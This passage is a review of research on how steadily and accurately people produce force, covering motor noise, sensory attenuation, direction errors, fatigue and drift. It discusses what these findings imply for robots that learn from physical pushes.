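Recordings from individual motor units give Nagamori and colleagues some support. In *A single low-dimensional neural component of spinal motor neuron activity*, Cabral, Inglis and colleagues (2025) found that one shared pattern explained 81% of the variance in slow changes in firing rate in a shin muscle and 75% in a finger muscle. This pattern also followed the force much better than the next most important pattern. However, the participants were tracking a target that rose and fell, so part of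 the shared pattern reflected the force they meant to produce. In *Motor Unit Behaviour in the Biceps Brachii*, a preliminary study, fluctuations in the shared signal explained only about a quarter of the differences in force variability.

A shared signal also isn't necessarily controllable. The brain could send a noisy command to every motor unit at once, and the person might be unable to make it steadier. Better evidence that control matters comes from experiments in which the variation changed while the muscle and target force stayed the same.

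In *Visuomotor Correction is a Robust Contributor to Force Variability*, people pressed sideways with the index finger, with and without a display of their force. The display raised older adults' average coefficient of variation from 3.3% to 4.0%, while young adults stayed at about 3.8%. Without the display, older adults were no less steady than young adults. *Modulation of Force below 1 Hz* reports a larger effect at a very light force, 2% of maximum voluntary contraction. Magnifying the display raised older adults' coefficient of variation from 6.3% to 9.0% and left that of young adults at 5.6%. The two groups were equally strong, so weakness does not explain the difference. Some of the extra variability that researchers have attributed to ageing muscles may come from how older people respond to a moving line on a screen.

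What a person has just done can also affect how steadily they apply force. In *Control of motor output during steady submaximal contractions*, people held a steady force with the muscles that lift the foot, ramped the force up and down, and then tried to hold the original force again. They were less steady the second time at all seven force levels tested, although they had not lost any strength.

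These findings make it hard to treat noise as a fixed property of a person's muscles, even if Nagamori and colleagues' model proves wrong in its details. If noise came only from the muscles, a robot that learns from pushes could measure it once for each person and allow for it from then on. If it depends on control, it may change when the person watches the cup instead of their hand, or when the arm resists more strongly. None of these experiments used a robot, so it is unclear whether seeing the cup move would make pushes steadier or, like the magnified display, less steady.

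### Variation within a push and between pushes

Nearly all the figures so far describe how much the force wavers within a single press. A robot is more affected by how much one press differs from the next. Suppose someone means to press with 10 newtons each time. Their first press might waver between 8.8 and 9.2 newtons and their second between 10.9 and 11.3. Each press is steady, with a variation of about 2%, but the second is more than 20% harder than the first. A robot that updates its weights throughout a press will average out most of the wavering, but it needs several presses to average out the difference between them.

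A person can keep their force steady during one attempt and still apply a different force on the next. *Effects of Carpal Tunnel Syndrome on Adaptation of Multi-Digit Forces* compared healthy people with people who had carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure on a nerve at the wrist affects feeling in the hand. Both groups lifted an object repeatedly. While holding it, the patients kept their grip force as steady as the healthy participants did, but their force varied more from one lift to the next. In both groups, grip force varied more between lifts at the moment the object left the table than during the hold. A brief push on a robot may be more like the start of a lift than the hold, because it ends before the person has had much time to adjust.

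The closest measurement to a brief push comes from *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2016). Twenty people briefly pressed a sensor with the right index finger, aiming for a peak force of 2 or 4 newtons. The screen showed nothing during the press and displayed the peak for 0.3 seconds afterwards. After 60 practice presses, the standard deviation between presses was 0.27 newtons at the 2-newton target and 0.43 newtons at the 4-newton target. These are coefficients of variation of about 13.5% and 11%, several times as large as the within-press figures for finger and thumb.

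When the force doubled, the noise grew by only about 60%. *Establishing Task-Relevant MVC Protocols for Modelling Sustained Isometric Force Variability* (Novak, Wilson and Newell, 2021) describes a matching pattern in earlier research. As force increases, the standard deviation tends to rise steadily or level off in brief presses, but to rise faster and faster in long holds.

Their own experiment also shows that percentages of MVC should be compared between studies with caution. They measured the MVC of 16 people as the highest force reached during a 6-second press, and that of another 16 as the average force over a 20-second press. The noise then followed a differently shaped curve in each group, partly because people in the first group could not sustain the highest target forces and pressed less hard.

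Part of the variation that He and colleagues measured may also have come from people trying to correct their errors. In a later stage of the experiment, the display sometimes showed a peak force up to 0.6 newtons above or below the true one. On the next press, people corrected for 34% of this false error at the 2-newton target and 42% at the 4-newton target. If they responded to their own random errors in the same way, their corrections would have added variation. In a simple model, each press is the person's aim plus a random error, and the aim then shifts to offset the same share of the miss. These shifts increase the standard deviation by about a tenth and make a press that was too hard slightly more likely to be followed by one that is too light.

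A person correcting a robot can't see the peak force of their push, but they can see the robot's new path and may adjust their next push in response, much as they would if they saw the force. If so, a robot that treats successive pushes as independent would be making a small mistake.

The duration of a push, which affects the weights as much as its force does, also varies. If force varies by 11% and duration varies independently by 10%, the total effect of the push varies by about 15%. The 10% is an assumption, since He and colleagues reported the variation in peak force, not duration. There is some evidence that timing also becomes less consistent with greater effort. In *Fluctuations in Human Corticospinal Activity Prior to Grasp*, people gripped with 5% or 30% of their strength. The speed at which force built up and the time at which it rose fastest both varied more from trial to trial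 in the harder grip.

Figures of 11 to 14% are probably optimistic for an ordinary user. The participants in He and colleagues' study had practised, knew the exact force they were aiming for and saw their result after every press. A person pushing a robot has none of these advantages, but can use stronger muscles and keep adjusting while the robot moves. The pushes that TATIC sorts, for example, last longer than a quick tap but are much shorter than the holds in most noise experiments.

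Research on the electrical activity of muscles gives higher figures, but these describe variation in the electrical signals rather than in force. *Normalized Index of Synergy for Evaluating the Coordination of Motor Commands* reports an average coefficient of variation of 13%, with a range of 8 to 25%, while people produced a steady force with the hand. Hasson, Gelina and Woo (2016) used 20% when they simulated the signals that drive a biceps in *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation*. Muscles and tendons smooth these signals before they become force, so a robot that read a person's intent from electrodes on the skin would receive a noisier signal than one that measured the push.

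### How many levels of force a robot could tell apart

One way to see what these percentages mean is to count how many strengths of push a robot could distinguish. Suppose that people push with between 2 and 20 newtons, and that each intended level takes up a band from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. Neighbouring bands may touch but not overlap. If the coefficient of variation is $c$, a level with mean $m$ takes up the band from $m(1-c)$ to $m(1+c)$. The top of each band is therefore $(1+c)/(1-c)$ times the bottom, and the number of bands that fit is

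$N = \dfrac{\ln(20/2)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1+c}{1-c}\right)}$

If the coefficient of variation is 5%, the top of each band is about 10.5% higher than the bottom, and about 23 bands fit. At 20%, the top is 50% higher, and only about 6 bands fit. The base-2 logarithm of the number of bands is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to pick out one band.

| Coefficient of variation | Where the figure comes from | Levels between 2 and 20 newtons | Bits |
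|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Close to the average for a held thumb press | 57.6 | 5.8 |
| 5% | Illustration | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| 11% | Brief finger presses at 4 newtons | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 13.5% | Brief finger presses at 2 newtons | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| 20% | Illustration | 5.7 | 2.5 |

The first row shows that the steadiness of a held force is a misleading measure of how precisely people can choose a force. The rows for brief presses extrapolate from measurements at 2 and 4 newtons to forces of up to 20 newtons, which none of these studies tested.

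The count also overstates how much a push conveys. If errors follow a bell curve, about a third of pushes will land outside their own band, so a push conveys fewer bits than the table lists. Widening the bands to two standard deviations on each side reduces the share of misread pushes to about 5%, but then only four or five levels fit at 11 to 13.5% noise. The count does not allow for bias either.

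If a person pushes three times with the same intention and the robot does not replan in between, averaging the pushes reduces 11% noise to about 6%. The number of one-standard-deviation force levels then rises from about 10 to 18.

Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule has no such levels and treats the force as exact. At 11% noise, two presses intended to be 10 newtons each would differ by at least 1 newton about half the time.

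## Systematic errors in the strength and direction of a push

The best-known evidence that people's pushes are biased as well as noisy comes from experiments in which people try to reproduce a force by pressing on their own finger, and press much too hard. Experiments with a lever or handle suggest that people don't push robots too hard by the same amount, because in those experiments people tend to press too hard when reproducing a weak force and too lightly when reproducing a strong one.

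### Pressing on one's own finger

*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) describes the force-matching task. Twelve people each rested their left index finger in a support while a motor pressed a lever onto the fingertip for three seconds, with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons. They then tried to reproduce this force on the same finger. In one condition, they pressed on it with the right index finger, through a force sensor. In the other, they used the right finger to move a joystick that controlled the motor.

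People consistently pressed too hard with the finger but were much more accurate with the joystick. In a plot of the force people produced against the force they had felt, the line for finger pressing started 0.53 newtons higher than the joystick line and was 49% steeper.

Later studies found errors of a similar size. *An improvement in perception of self-generated tactile stimuli following theta-burst stimulation* (Voss, Bays and colleagues, 2007) tested 16 people at 1 to 3 newtons and found that 27 to 30% of the force they produced was excess. If 28% is excess, a person who has felt 2 newtons presses with about 2.8. In *Methodological considerations for the force-matching task* (McNaughton, Hope and colleagues, 2022), 138 people pressed with an average of 0.47 newtons too much. With a slider, which replaced the joystick, they produced 0.27 newtons too little.

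| Force felt (newtons) | Force produced by pressing directly | Force produced with the slider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.49 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 2.02 | 1.30 | 0.72 |
| 2.0 | 2.53 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 2.89 | 2.01 | 0.88 |

People varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation of the direct-pressing error was 0.76 newtons, larger than the average error. If the errors followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the participants pressed too lightly. Each person's error was stable, though. When McNaughton and colleagues compared the two halves of each person's trials, the reliability was 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the error did not shrink over the session. The error is therefore a bias whose size, and sometimes direction, depends on the person.

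The error also grew as people kept pressing. It was larger between 2.5 and 3 seconds after the signal to start than between 1 and 1.5 seconds. The researchers left out the first second because forces vary so much then, but many pushes on a robot would be over within that second.

### Why the force feels weaker

The usual explanation is sensory attenuation, the weakening of sensations that a person's own action produces. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of that command to predict the resulting sensation and reduces the predicted part. A touch from outside comes with no such prediction, so it feels stronger, and people have to press harder to make their own press feel as strong as the motor's. Moving a slider sideways doesn't normally cause pressure on the other hand, so the brain can't reliably predict that pressure and the sensation stays at full strength.

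Kilteni, Andersson and colleagues (2018), in *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement*, tested how much this weakening depends on the position of the hands. The motor pressed on the left finger while participants pressed a sensor with the right one, and afterwards they used a slider to reproduce the force they had felt from the motor. When the sensor was directly above the left finger, they reproduced an average of 1.90 newtons, compared with 2.09 when they kept the right hand relaxed. Only imagining the press had about the same effect. In a second group, whose sensor was 25 centimetres to the side, neither pressing nor imagining made a significant difference. The weakening seems to occur only when one hand could plausibly be touching the other.

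The experiment by Voss and colleagues also supports the idea that people predict the sensation of their own push. They used magnetic pulses to temporarily make the motor cortex on one side of the brain less excitable. People then overshot less, but only when they pressed with the hand that side controls. Voss and colleagues suggest that the pulses created a mismatch between the predicted sensation and the actual one.

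A rival explanation is that any effort by the pressing finger dulls sensation in the other finger, with no prediction involved. This could also explain why people overshoot less with a slider, which takes less effort than pressing. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, checked this by reanalysing an experiment in which the motor passed on half, all or twice the force of the press. To produce the same sensation, people had to press about four times as hard when the motor halved the force as when it doubled it. Sensation was weakened by nearly the same amount in all three conditions, which is hard to explain if effort causes the weakening.

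### Noisy predictions

Valè and colleagues also modeled the task mathematically. In their model, a person feels the motor's force, remembers it, and then adjusts their own force until it feels the same. Each step adds some error. Because people go through the same steps with the slider, the researchers could isolate the effect of attenuation by comparing the two conditions with each other rather than with the original force.

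They tested two ways in which attenuation might work. It might subtract a fixed amount from the sensation, so that people press a fixed amount too hard. Or it might divide the sensation by some factor $K$, so that

$F_{\text{direct}} = K \times F_{\text{slider}}$

where $F_{\text{direct}}$ and $F_{\text{slider}}$ are the forces that a person produces in the two conditions after feeling the same force. Division fitted better in every group they examined, although among patients with schizophrenia the difference was small. In the main data set, which came from 121 people, $K$ averaged 1.61. This means that a force people produced themselves felt 38% weaker than the same force from the slider.

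The figures from McNaughton and colleagues fall between the two versions. The gap between pressing and using the slider was not fixed, but widened from 0.61 to 0.88 newtons as the force rose. The ratio between them fell from about 1.7 to 1.4, though it would have stayed the same if attenuation only divided the sensation.

In the model, the prediction is noisy, so $K$ varies from one press to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Suppose that a person using the slider produces 2 newtons on average, with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.2 newtons, or 10%. When the same person presses directly, the average rises to 3.2 newtons and the standard deviation to 0.44, or about 14%. Valè and colleagues found such extra variation in all their data sets, even when they compared presses of equal average strength. They averaged each press over half a second, which should have removed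 most of the wavering caused by the muscles.

The bias grows with age. $K$ averaged 1.45 in young adults, 1.71 in middle-aged adults and 1.97 in older adults, so the older group pressed nearly twice as hard directly as with the slider. This increase doesn't necessarily reflect a decline in brain function. De Witte, Matthijs and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults*, used the overshoot as one of several measures of how well the cerebellum works, a part of the brain that helps predict the results of movements. They concluded that cerebellar functions stay intact even in people over 80, although general sensation and motor control decline.

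### Why the overshoot may not carry over to robots

A person who pushes a robot arm is not pressing on their own finger, and the arm may be further from their other hand than the 25 centimetres at which Kilteni and colleagues found no attenuation. When people controlled a machine with a slider, they pressed slightly too lightly, if anything. A robot that divided every push by 1.61 to correct for attenuation would therefore probably introduce an error, and dividing an older person's push by 1.97 would probably introduce a larger one.

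The tasks also have different goals. In force matching, people have to reproduce a particular force, while someone who presses a robot's cup down usually wants the cup to be lower and has no force in mind. They can watch the cup and stop pressing when it is low enough, so misjudging how hard they are pressing may matter less.

Voss and colleagues note that touch generally feels weaker in a moving body part, whatever causes the touch, so the pushing hand might still feel the robot's resistance as weaker than it is. The force-matching experiments cannot show how large this effect would be, because they measured sensation in the resting finger.

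Older people may also grip the robot harder than they need to. In a separate task, de Witte and colleagues asked people to hold an object that needed a grip of 1.18 newtons. Young adults gripped it with 2.7 newtons on average, adults aged 55 to 70 with 4.6, and those over 80 with 6.1. Only the oldest group differed significantly from the young adults. A robot that measured grip force on its handle could misinterpret this safety margin as a sign that the person was insisting on the correction.

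### When the robot pushes back

Another experiment by Shergill and colleagues, in which two people pressed on each other, may be closer to the case of a robot that resists a push. In each of six pairs, both people rested their left index finger under a sensor. A motor started each round by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. Each had been told to match the force they had just received, and neither knew what the other had been told.

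The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn. Eight such increases would take 0.25 newtons to about 3.3, close to the reported total rise of 3.2 newtons. The researchers attributed the increase to sensory attenuation, because if both people feel their own presses as weaker than they are, each will return more force than they received. If sensory attenuation were the only cause, a person and a robot that returned each other's force could push harder and harder.

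Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, found that the forces two people exchange do not keep rising. They first had eight people feel a force from a robotic lever and then try to match it by pressing back with the same finger. People pressed too hard after forces below about 2 newtons and too lightly after stronger ones. Sixteen pairs then exchanged forces through two linked levers, with a curtain between them. Whether the pairs started at 2 newtons or at 10, their forces moved towards the level at which individuals had been accurate.

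The pairs in the 2003 experiment started at 0.25 newtons, far below that level, so the researchers may have seen only the rise towards it. Takagi and colleagues also point out that the individuals in that experiment felt the force they produced through a second finger, whereas people who press on a partner feel it only through the pressing finger. Attenuation of self-touch is therefore a doubtful explanation for the pairs' behaviour.

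The force also depended on the social situation. In another 15 pairs, who sat face to face without a curtain, 22 of the 30 people returned much less force than they had received, and the force quickly faded. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that the partner's gaze or closeness may have mattered. Knowing that they were pressing on a person was not enough to reduce the force, because the pairs behind the curtain also knew this and behaved much like people alone with a robot.

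Muramatsu, Itaguchi and Katsura (2022), in *Involuntary Stabilization in Discrete-Event Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced one of the partners with a robot. It pressed on a person's finger for two seconds, the person pressed back with what felt like the same force, and the robot then returned exactly the force it had received. This went on for 20 turns each. They fitted the responses of 12 people with a curve that is roughly

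$\dfrac{h}{r} = \left(\dfrac{r}{\gamma}\right)^{-0.625}$

where $r$ is the robot's force, $h$ is the force that the person returns, and $\gamma$ is the force at which that person is accurate. The average $\gamma$ was 2.1 newtons. According to the curve, someone with this average would respond to 1 newton with 1.6 and to 10 newtons with 3.8. If the robot then returned the 3.8 newtons, the person would answer with 2.7, and on the next turn with 2.3.

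The forces moved towards each person's own level but did not settle exactly on it. Within about 23% of the level, random errors were larger than the pull towards it, and exchanges that began that close tended to drift away. After 20 turns, 59% of the exchanges were within 25% of the predicted level.

The researchers repeated the experiment with six people who gripped the end of a small robot and pushed from the wrist, which is closer to how someone would correct a robot arm. The same pattern appeared but was much less regular. The level averaged 5.6 newtons with a standard deviation of 5.4, and only 28% of the exchanges ended within 25% of it. An estimate of one person's bias would be little help in correcting another's.

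None of this suggests that people and robots will escalate without limit. An arm under impedance control resists while the person is pushing, rather than taking turns, and if the person holds it still, its resistance equals their push. The turn-taking experiments apply more directly to a robot that nudges a person and waits for a nudge in return.

They also suggest a problem for a robot that infers what a person wants from how hard they push. On the fitted curve, when the robot's force rises tenfold, from 1 to 10 newtons, the force people return rises only 2.4-fold. With random variation of 11%, the robot could distinguish about ten levels of force in a tenfold range, but only about four in a 2.4-fold range. It could rescale the forces to undo the compression, but this would magnify the random variation too. The problem arises only if people choose their force by comparing it with one they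 have felt. They may use a wider range when they freely choose how hard to push.

### Larger forces, and positions instead of forces

The finger experiments used forces of up to 10 newtons. Onneweer, Mugge and Schouten (2013), in *Human force reproduction error depends upon force level*, tested ten people at six levels from 10 to 160 newtons. Participants pushed with the right hand against a fixed handle, first with a display of their force, and then tried to reproduce that force without the display. They pushed too hard at levels up to 40 newtons and too lightly at 130 newtons and above.

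Attenuation does not easily explain this result, because people had produced the original force themselves, with the same hand. Any weakening should have affected both pushes equally and cancelled out. Onneweer and colleagues conclude that attenuation cannot be the only cause of errors in reproducing force.

A second possible cause is memory. When people remember a force, they tend to shift it towards the average of the forces they felt on earlier trials. Valè and colleagues found signs of this shift with the slider, especially in older people. The shift would make people overshoot weak forces and undershoot strong ones in any experiment that mixed the two, so the force at which overshooting changes to undershooting should depend on which forces the experimenters chose.

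| What people pushed with | Forces tested (newtons) | Force at which the error changed from too hard to too light |
|---|---|---|
| Index finger (Takagi and colleagues) | 0.5 to 10 | About 2 |
| Index finger (Muramatsu and colleagues) | 1 to 10 | 2.1 |
| Wrist, gripping a handle (Muramatsu and colleagues) | 0.5 to 5 | 5.6 |
| Big toe (Muramatsu and colleagues) | 2.5 to 25 | 12.5 |
| Hand against a fixed handle (Onneweer and colleagues) | 10 to 160 | Between 40 and 130 |

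Memory can't explain all the results in the table. The middle of the range was about 5 newtons in both finger experiments, but the error changed sign at about 2 newtons. With the wrist, it changed sign at an average of 5.6 newtons, which was above every force in the test. The part of the body seems to matter as well. People would tend to undershoot a 10-newton push with a finger, because it is strong for a finger, and overshoot it with a hand on a handle, because it is weak for a hand. People probably correct robots with something closer to a hand on a handle, so a modest overshoot is plausible, but for a different reason from the one the finger-pressing experiments suggest.

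People may be better at reproducing a position than a force. In *Force reproduction error depends on force level* (2016), participants also had to return a handle to a position they had just held, while a device pushed against them with a constant force. They made errors, but these did not depend on how hard the device pushed.

If this holds for robots, the distance someone moves the cup might be better evidence of what they want than the force they use. Someone who wants it 10 centimetres lower may be able to put it there whether the arm resists lightly or strongly, as long as they can move the arm that far. The participants knew they had to reproduce a position, but a person correcting a stiff arm might push until they felt they had conveyed the correction and let go before the cup reached the height they wanted.

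Controlling force is also harder during movement. In *Dynamic Primitives Limit Human Force Regulation During Motion* (2022), people tried to regulate their force while moving along an ellipse. Their errors fell at first but soon stopped falling, even though they kept practicing and could see their force on a display. The errors also varied with position on the ellipse, so the researchers rejected the idea that people control force and motion independently. When people correct a robot carrying a cup, a push halfway to the table could therefore have a different bias from a push near the end, and an experienced user could have much the same bias as someone with only a little practice.

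### Forces feel stronger in some directions

Equally strong pushes can feel stronger or weaker depending on their direction. In *Haptic perception of force magnitude and its relation to postural arm dynamics*, Van Beek, Bergmann Tiest and colleagues (2015) asked 12 people to hold a ball-shaped handle, resist forces of 2 to 6 newtons from 26 directions, and give a number for how strong each one felt. Forces at right angles to the line between hand and shoulder felt about 50% stronger than forces along that line. Forces felt strongest when they ran roughly from side to side. The pattern was similar in all 12 people and at all five strengths.

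*Anisotropy in the Haptic Perception of Force Direction and Magnitude* (van Beek, Bergmann Tiest and Kappers, 2013), an earlier experiment in the horizontal plane, suggested a reason. The arm is stiffest roughly along the line from hand to shoulder, so resisting a force in that direction takes less effort. If people judge a force by that effort, forces along that line should feel weaker.

The 2015 study tested this by measuring arm stiffness, damping and inertia in another group of people. If any one of these explained the pattern on its own, it should have been greatest at 90 degrees to the direction in which forces felt strongest. The measured angles were 70 degrees for stiffness, 54 for damping and 39 for inertia. None of them explains the pattern alone, though some combination might.

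These experiments measured the force people felt, not the force they produced. If people tried to make all their corrections feel equally strong, they would pull the robot towards themselves with 15 newtons for every 10 they used to push it sideways, and the robot would infer that they cared more about distance from their body. But nobody has shown that people choose their corrections this way. Van Beek and colleagues note that people handle objects normally in many positions, so they may learn to compensate for the difference.

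A more likely consequence is that people fail to notice some of their mistakes. Suppose someone pushes the cup sideways, away from a laptop, with 10 newtons and accidentally pulls it towards themselves with 3. If the pull feels a third weaker relative to the push, it will seem like 2 newtons. The combined force is 17 degrees off course but would seem only 11 degrees off. This assumes that people work out direction from the felt strength of each part of a force, which may be wrong. People in the 2013 experiment misjudged the direction of forces, but their errors differed from person to person.

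### Errors in the direction people push

*Perception and Reproduction of Force Direction in the Horizontal Plane* (Toffin, McIntyre and colleagues, 2003) measured the direction of the forces people produced. Participants held a joystick still while it pushed on the hand in one of 24 directions. In one task, the joystick then pushed again, and participants turned a dial until the new push seemed to come from the same direction as the first. In the other, a spring-like force held the joystick in place, and participants had to push against it with the same force they had used to resist the first push.

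People made consistent errors in direction when they pushed, but their answers showed no systematic distortion when they adjusted the dial. The researchers could predict these errors from how the arm's stiffness varied with direction, and could alter them by changing how the joystick responded to the hand.

A difference in tasks can explain why the result for the dial seems to conflict with the distortions in felt direction that van Beek and colleagues reported. With the dial, people compared two forces on the same hand, so any distortion that affected both would cancel out. Van Beek and colleagues asked for the direction of a single force, so any distortion would remain in the answer.

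Toffin and colleagues conclude that people remember a force as the muscle activity it required, not as an arrow with a length and a direction. A simple model shows how this could send a push off course. Suppose the person repeats the muscle activity that produced the right force when the hand was still. If the hand now moves as it pushes, the arm behaves like a spring that is partly relaxing, and some of the force is lost. In any one direction, the fraction that remains is

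$\dfrac{k_{\text{robot}}}{k_{\text{robot}} + k_{\text{arm}}}$

where the two values of $k$ are the stiffnesses of the robot and the person's arm. The person loses more force in the direction in which their arm is stiffer, which turns the push away from that direction.

In an illustrative model, a person's arm has a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre along the line from hand to shoulder and 150 across it, and the person aims a push exactly halfway between these two directions. The push turns by about 3.5 degrees against a robot with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and by about 10 degrees against one with a stiffness of 200, so the softer robot receives a less accurate direction. A real person would see the robot moving the wrong way and could adjust, and would also change the stiffness of their own arm by tensing opposing muscles.

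The simulation by Losey and colleagues assumed a simpler error, a constant pull towards the person's body. The joystick results confirm that people's pushes can have a consistent error in direction, but they do not support a constant pull. A constant pull would add the same unwanted force to every push, whereas an error caused by the arm's stiffness depends on the direction in which the person is aiming. In the model above, the stiffness error disappears when the person pushes straight along or straight across the line to the shoulder, and it changes sign on either side of that line.

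Errors in aiming may add to these. *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames* draws on 30 years of experiments in which people reached for targets. It attributes most of their consistent errors to a mismatch between where things are relative to the eyes and where they are relative to the body, rather than to the mechanics of the arm. The errors varied with the target's location. Someone who looks at where they want the cup and pushes towards it might make the same mistake. The direction of their error would then change as the robot moved past them, even if they wanted the same thing throughout.

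## Fatigue and drift during long or repeated corrections

Near the end of a long session, a person may push a robot with less force than at the start, even though they object to its motion just as much. Their muscles may no longer be able to produce as much force, which physiologists call neuromuscular fatigue. They may also misjudge how hard they are pushing, because a given force feels different in a tired arm. Rest restores tired muscles, but even a fully rested person's force tends to drop when they hold a push for many seconds without a display of its force.

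### Why effort and force come apart

Tired muscle fibres pull less strongly, so the nervous system has to activate more motor units, or make them fire faster, to produce the same force. The pathway from the brain's motor cortex to the muscle can also become less excitable, as Sharples, Gould and colleagues (2016) found in *Cortical Mechanisms of Central Fatigue and Sense of Effort* when 12 people tired a finger muscle with repeated three-second presses. The brain then has to send a stronger command for the same push, and the push feels harder.

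Perceived effort can rise much faster than force. *Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Attenuates the Perception of Force Output Production* describes earlier findings that, during long, gentle contractions, perceived effort rises well beyond the increase in the muscle's electrical activity. Activity that feels like mild effort in a rested muscle can feel like a large effort in a tired one.

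Suppose someone can press down with at most 100 newtons when rested and 70 when tired. A 10-newton push takes 10% of their strength when rested and about 14% when tired. If they then try to match how hard the first push felt, and if perceived effort depends only on the share of strength they use, they will press with only 7 newtons.

In a test based on this idea, Sharples and colleagues had people press at 50% of maximum voluntary contraction (MVC), then removed the display and had them adjust their force for 30 seconds so that it kept feeling the same. The force dropped, and the researchers used the drop as a measure of effort. But force also drops when rested people hold a much lighter press without a display, so effort may not explain the whole drop.

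### Judging force by effort or by tension

The example assumes that people judge how hard they are pushing by the command they send to their muscles. They could instead rely on sensors in the arm, such as Golgi tendon organs, which respond to tension where muscle meets tendon. As they tired, people who relied on the command would push more weakly without meaning to, while those who relied on tension would keep pushing with the same force but find it harder.

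The best-known evidence that people judge force partly by the motor command comes from experiments that tire one arm. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Recovery of pinch force sense after short-term fatigue* that people who produce a force with the tired arm and try to match it with the fresh one press too hard with the fresh arm. They seem to match the effort instead of the force.

Researchers still disagree about where the feeling of effort comes from. *Dietary interventions interact with the perception of effort and enhance endurance performance* sets out the view that the feeling comes from a copy of the motor command, and that muscle signals affect it only indirectly, by changing the command. *A hierarchical integration model of effort perception* argues that the brain combines muscle signals with its own signals before the person feels any effort.

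Both may be partly right if the answer depends on the task. *The sensory origin of the sense of effort is context-dependent* tested this in the muscles that bend the elbow, using a two-arm task and a one-arm task. According to *Cancer survivors post-chemotherapy exhibit unique proprioceptive deficits in proximal limbs*, muscle spindles, which sense stretch, contributed to effort in the one-arm task, while both central and muscle signals contributed in the two-arm task. People usually correct a robot with one arm, which slightly favours the explanation based on muscle sensors. If that explanation is right, the two-arm experiments exaggerate how much a tired person's pushes would weaken.

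### Force sense in a tired hand

In a one-handed test by Li and colleagues, twenty young adults pinched a sensor as hard as they could until their force had halved, which took about half a minute. Before this and at six points afterwards, they used a display to produce a target force of 10% of their maximum voluntary contraction, relaxed with their eyes closed, and then tried to reproduce the force.

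The average error, ignoring its direction, rose from 0.68 newtons before the exercise to 1.22 immediately after it, or from roughly 11% to 20% of the target, which averaged about 6 newtons. The error fell to 0.83 newtons after 10 seconds and 0.76 after 30, and the researchers concluded that force sense had fully recovered within a minute.

On average, people pressed too hard, by 0.32 newtons before the exercise and 0.80 newtons immediately after it. The researchers compared each figure with zero but didn't compare the two, so the bias may not have grown. People's errors also varied widely. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of people pressed too lightly right after the exercise.

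Li and colleagues attribute the larger errors to disturbed sensors in the muscle and tendon. They argue that such a short effort tires the muscle without changing the sense of effort. Muscle recovery could also explain the errors. A muscle recovers quickly after an all-out squeeze, so it may have been slightly stronger when people reproduced the force than when they produced the target force a few seconds earlier. The same command to the muscle would then have produced too much force.

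### Steadiness and movement after fatigue

Tired muscles also produce less steady force, but mainly when people work without breaks. *The Neuromuscular Fatigue-Induced Loss of Muscle Force Control* (Pethick and Tallent, 2022) reviews an experiment in which people bent the elbow at 30% of their maximum force. When they alternated six seconds of effort with four of rest, their force stayed equally steady for 30 minutes. When they held the force continuously, it became less and less steady, and they had to stop in under five minutes. A continuous contraction squeezes the blood vessels that supply the muscle, and breaks let the blood return.

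With regular breaks, the knee muscles stayed steady for 30 minutes at about 15% and 27% of maximal voluntary contraction (MVC), but not above a threshold of roughly 30%. Force becomes less steady after muscles work while being stretched than after they work while shortening, even if both cause the same loss of strength. Holding back an advancing robot arm stretches some of a person's muscles while they work.

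These figures describe wavering within a single press. Li and colleagues measured variation from one press to the next and found no significant change after fatigue, so it is unclear whether fatigue adds to the variation between pushes. That variation affects a robot's estimate more than wavering within one push does.

Losing strength does not necessarily make movements worse. In *The Effects of Varying Intensities of Unilateral Handgrip Fatigue on Bilateral Movement* (Knorz, Andrushko and colleagues, 2025), 30 people gripped a sensor with the right hand 270 times in nine minutes, for one second each time. Each person did this at three levels of force, with 20-minute breaks between them.

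| Target grip force (% of MVC) | Strength afterwards, compared with before | Exertion rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% lower | 2.6 |
| 50 | 29% lower | 3.5 |
| 75 | 27% lower | 4.5 |

The 9% loss after the lightest grips may not be real, because the researchers took the best of three attempts before the task and only one attempt after it. The ratings were also a poor measure of how tired a person's muscles were. In the hardest condition, they did not correlate significantly with the decline in force or the loss of strength.

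After each round of gripping, people held a robot's two handles and used them to knock away falling virtual balls for four minutes. They hit about as many balls after the hard grips as after the light ones, and neither hand moved significantly faster or slower. Knorz and colleagues suggest that the task used different muscles from the gripping. The task also measured where the hands went but not how hard they pushed, so a person with a tired grip might guide a robot along the right path and still give it misleading forces.

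### Drift without fatigue

In *Force matching* (2024), Pawłowski, Ricotta and colleagues had 12 young adults press on sensors with the index and ring fingers of one hand, at 20% of their maximum voluntary contraction. In some trials, the display of their force disappeared after five seconds and they had to keep the force constant for another 20 seconds. Their force fell by about 20% on average. At some point in most trials, they also had to match the force with the other hand, whose force was never displayed.

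Participants first pressed too hard with the matching hand, as people also do when sensory attenuation weakens the feel of their own touch, and then that hand's force drifted down by about 11%. Afterwards, all 12 participants were confident that they had followed the instructions, which included keeping the first hand's force constant. So asking users whether they are still pushing equally hard would probably not reveal a drift.

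Pawłowski and colleagues think that force drifts because people gradually relax the muscles that oppose the press, and the brain does not properly account for this when it judges force. Others have suggested that people forget the target force. Pawłowski and colleagues dispute this, citing an experiment in which force drifted less when people pressed against a softer spring, although softness should not help anyone remember a force. If the same holds for robots, people would push more steadily on an arm that yields easily than on a stiff one.

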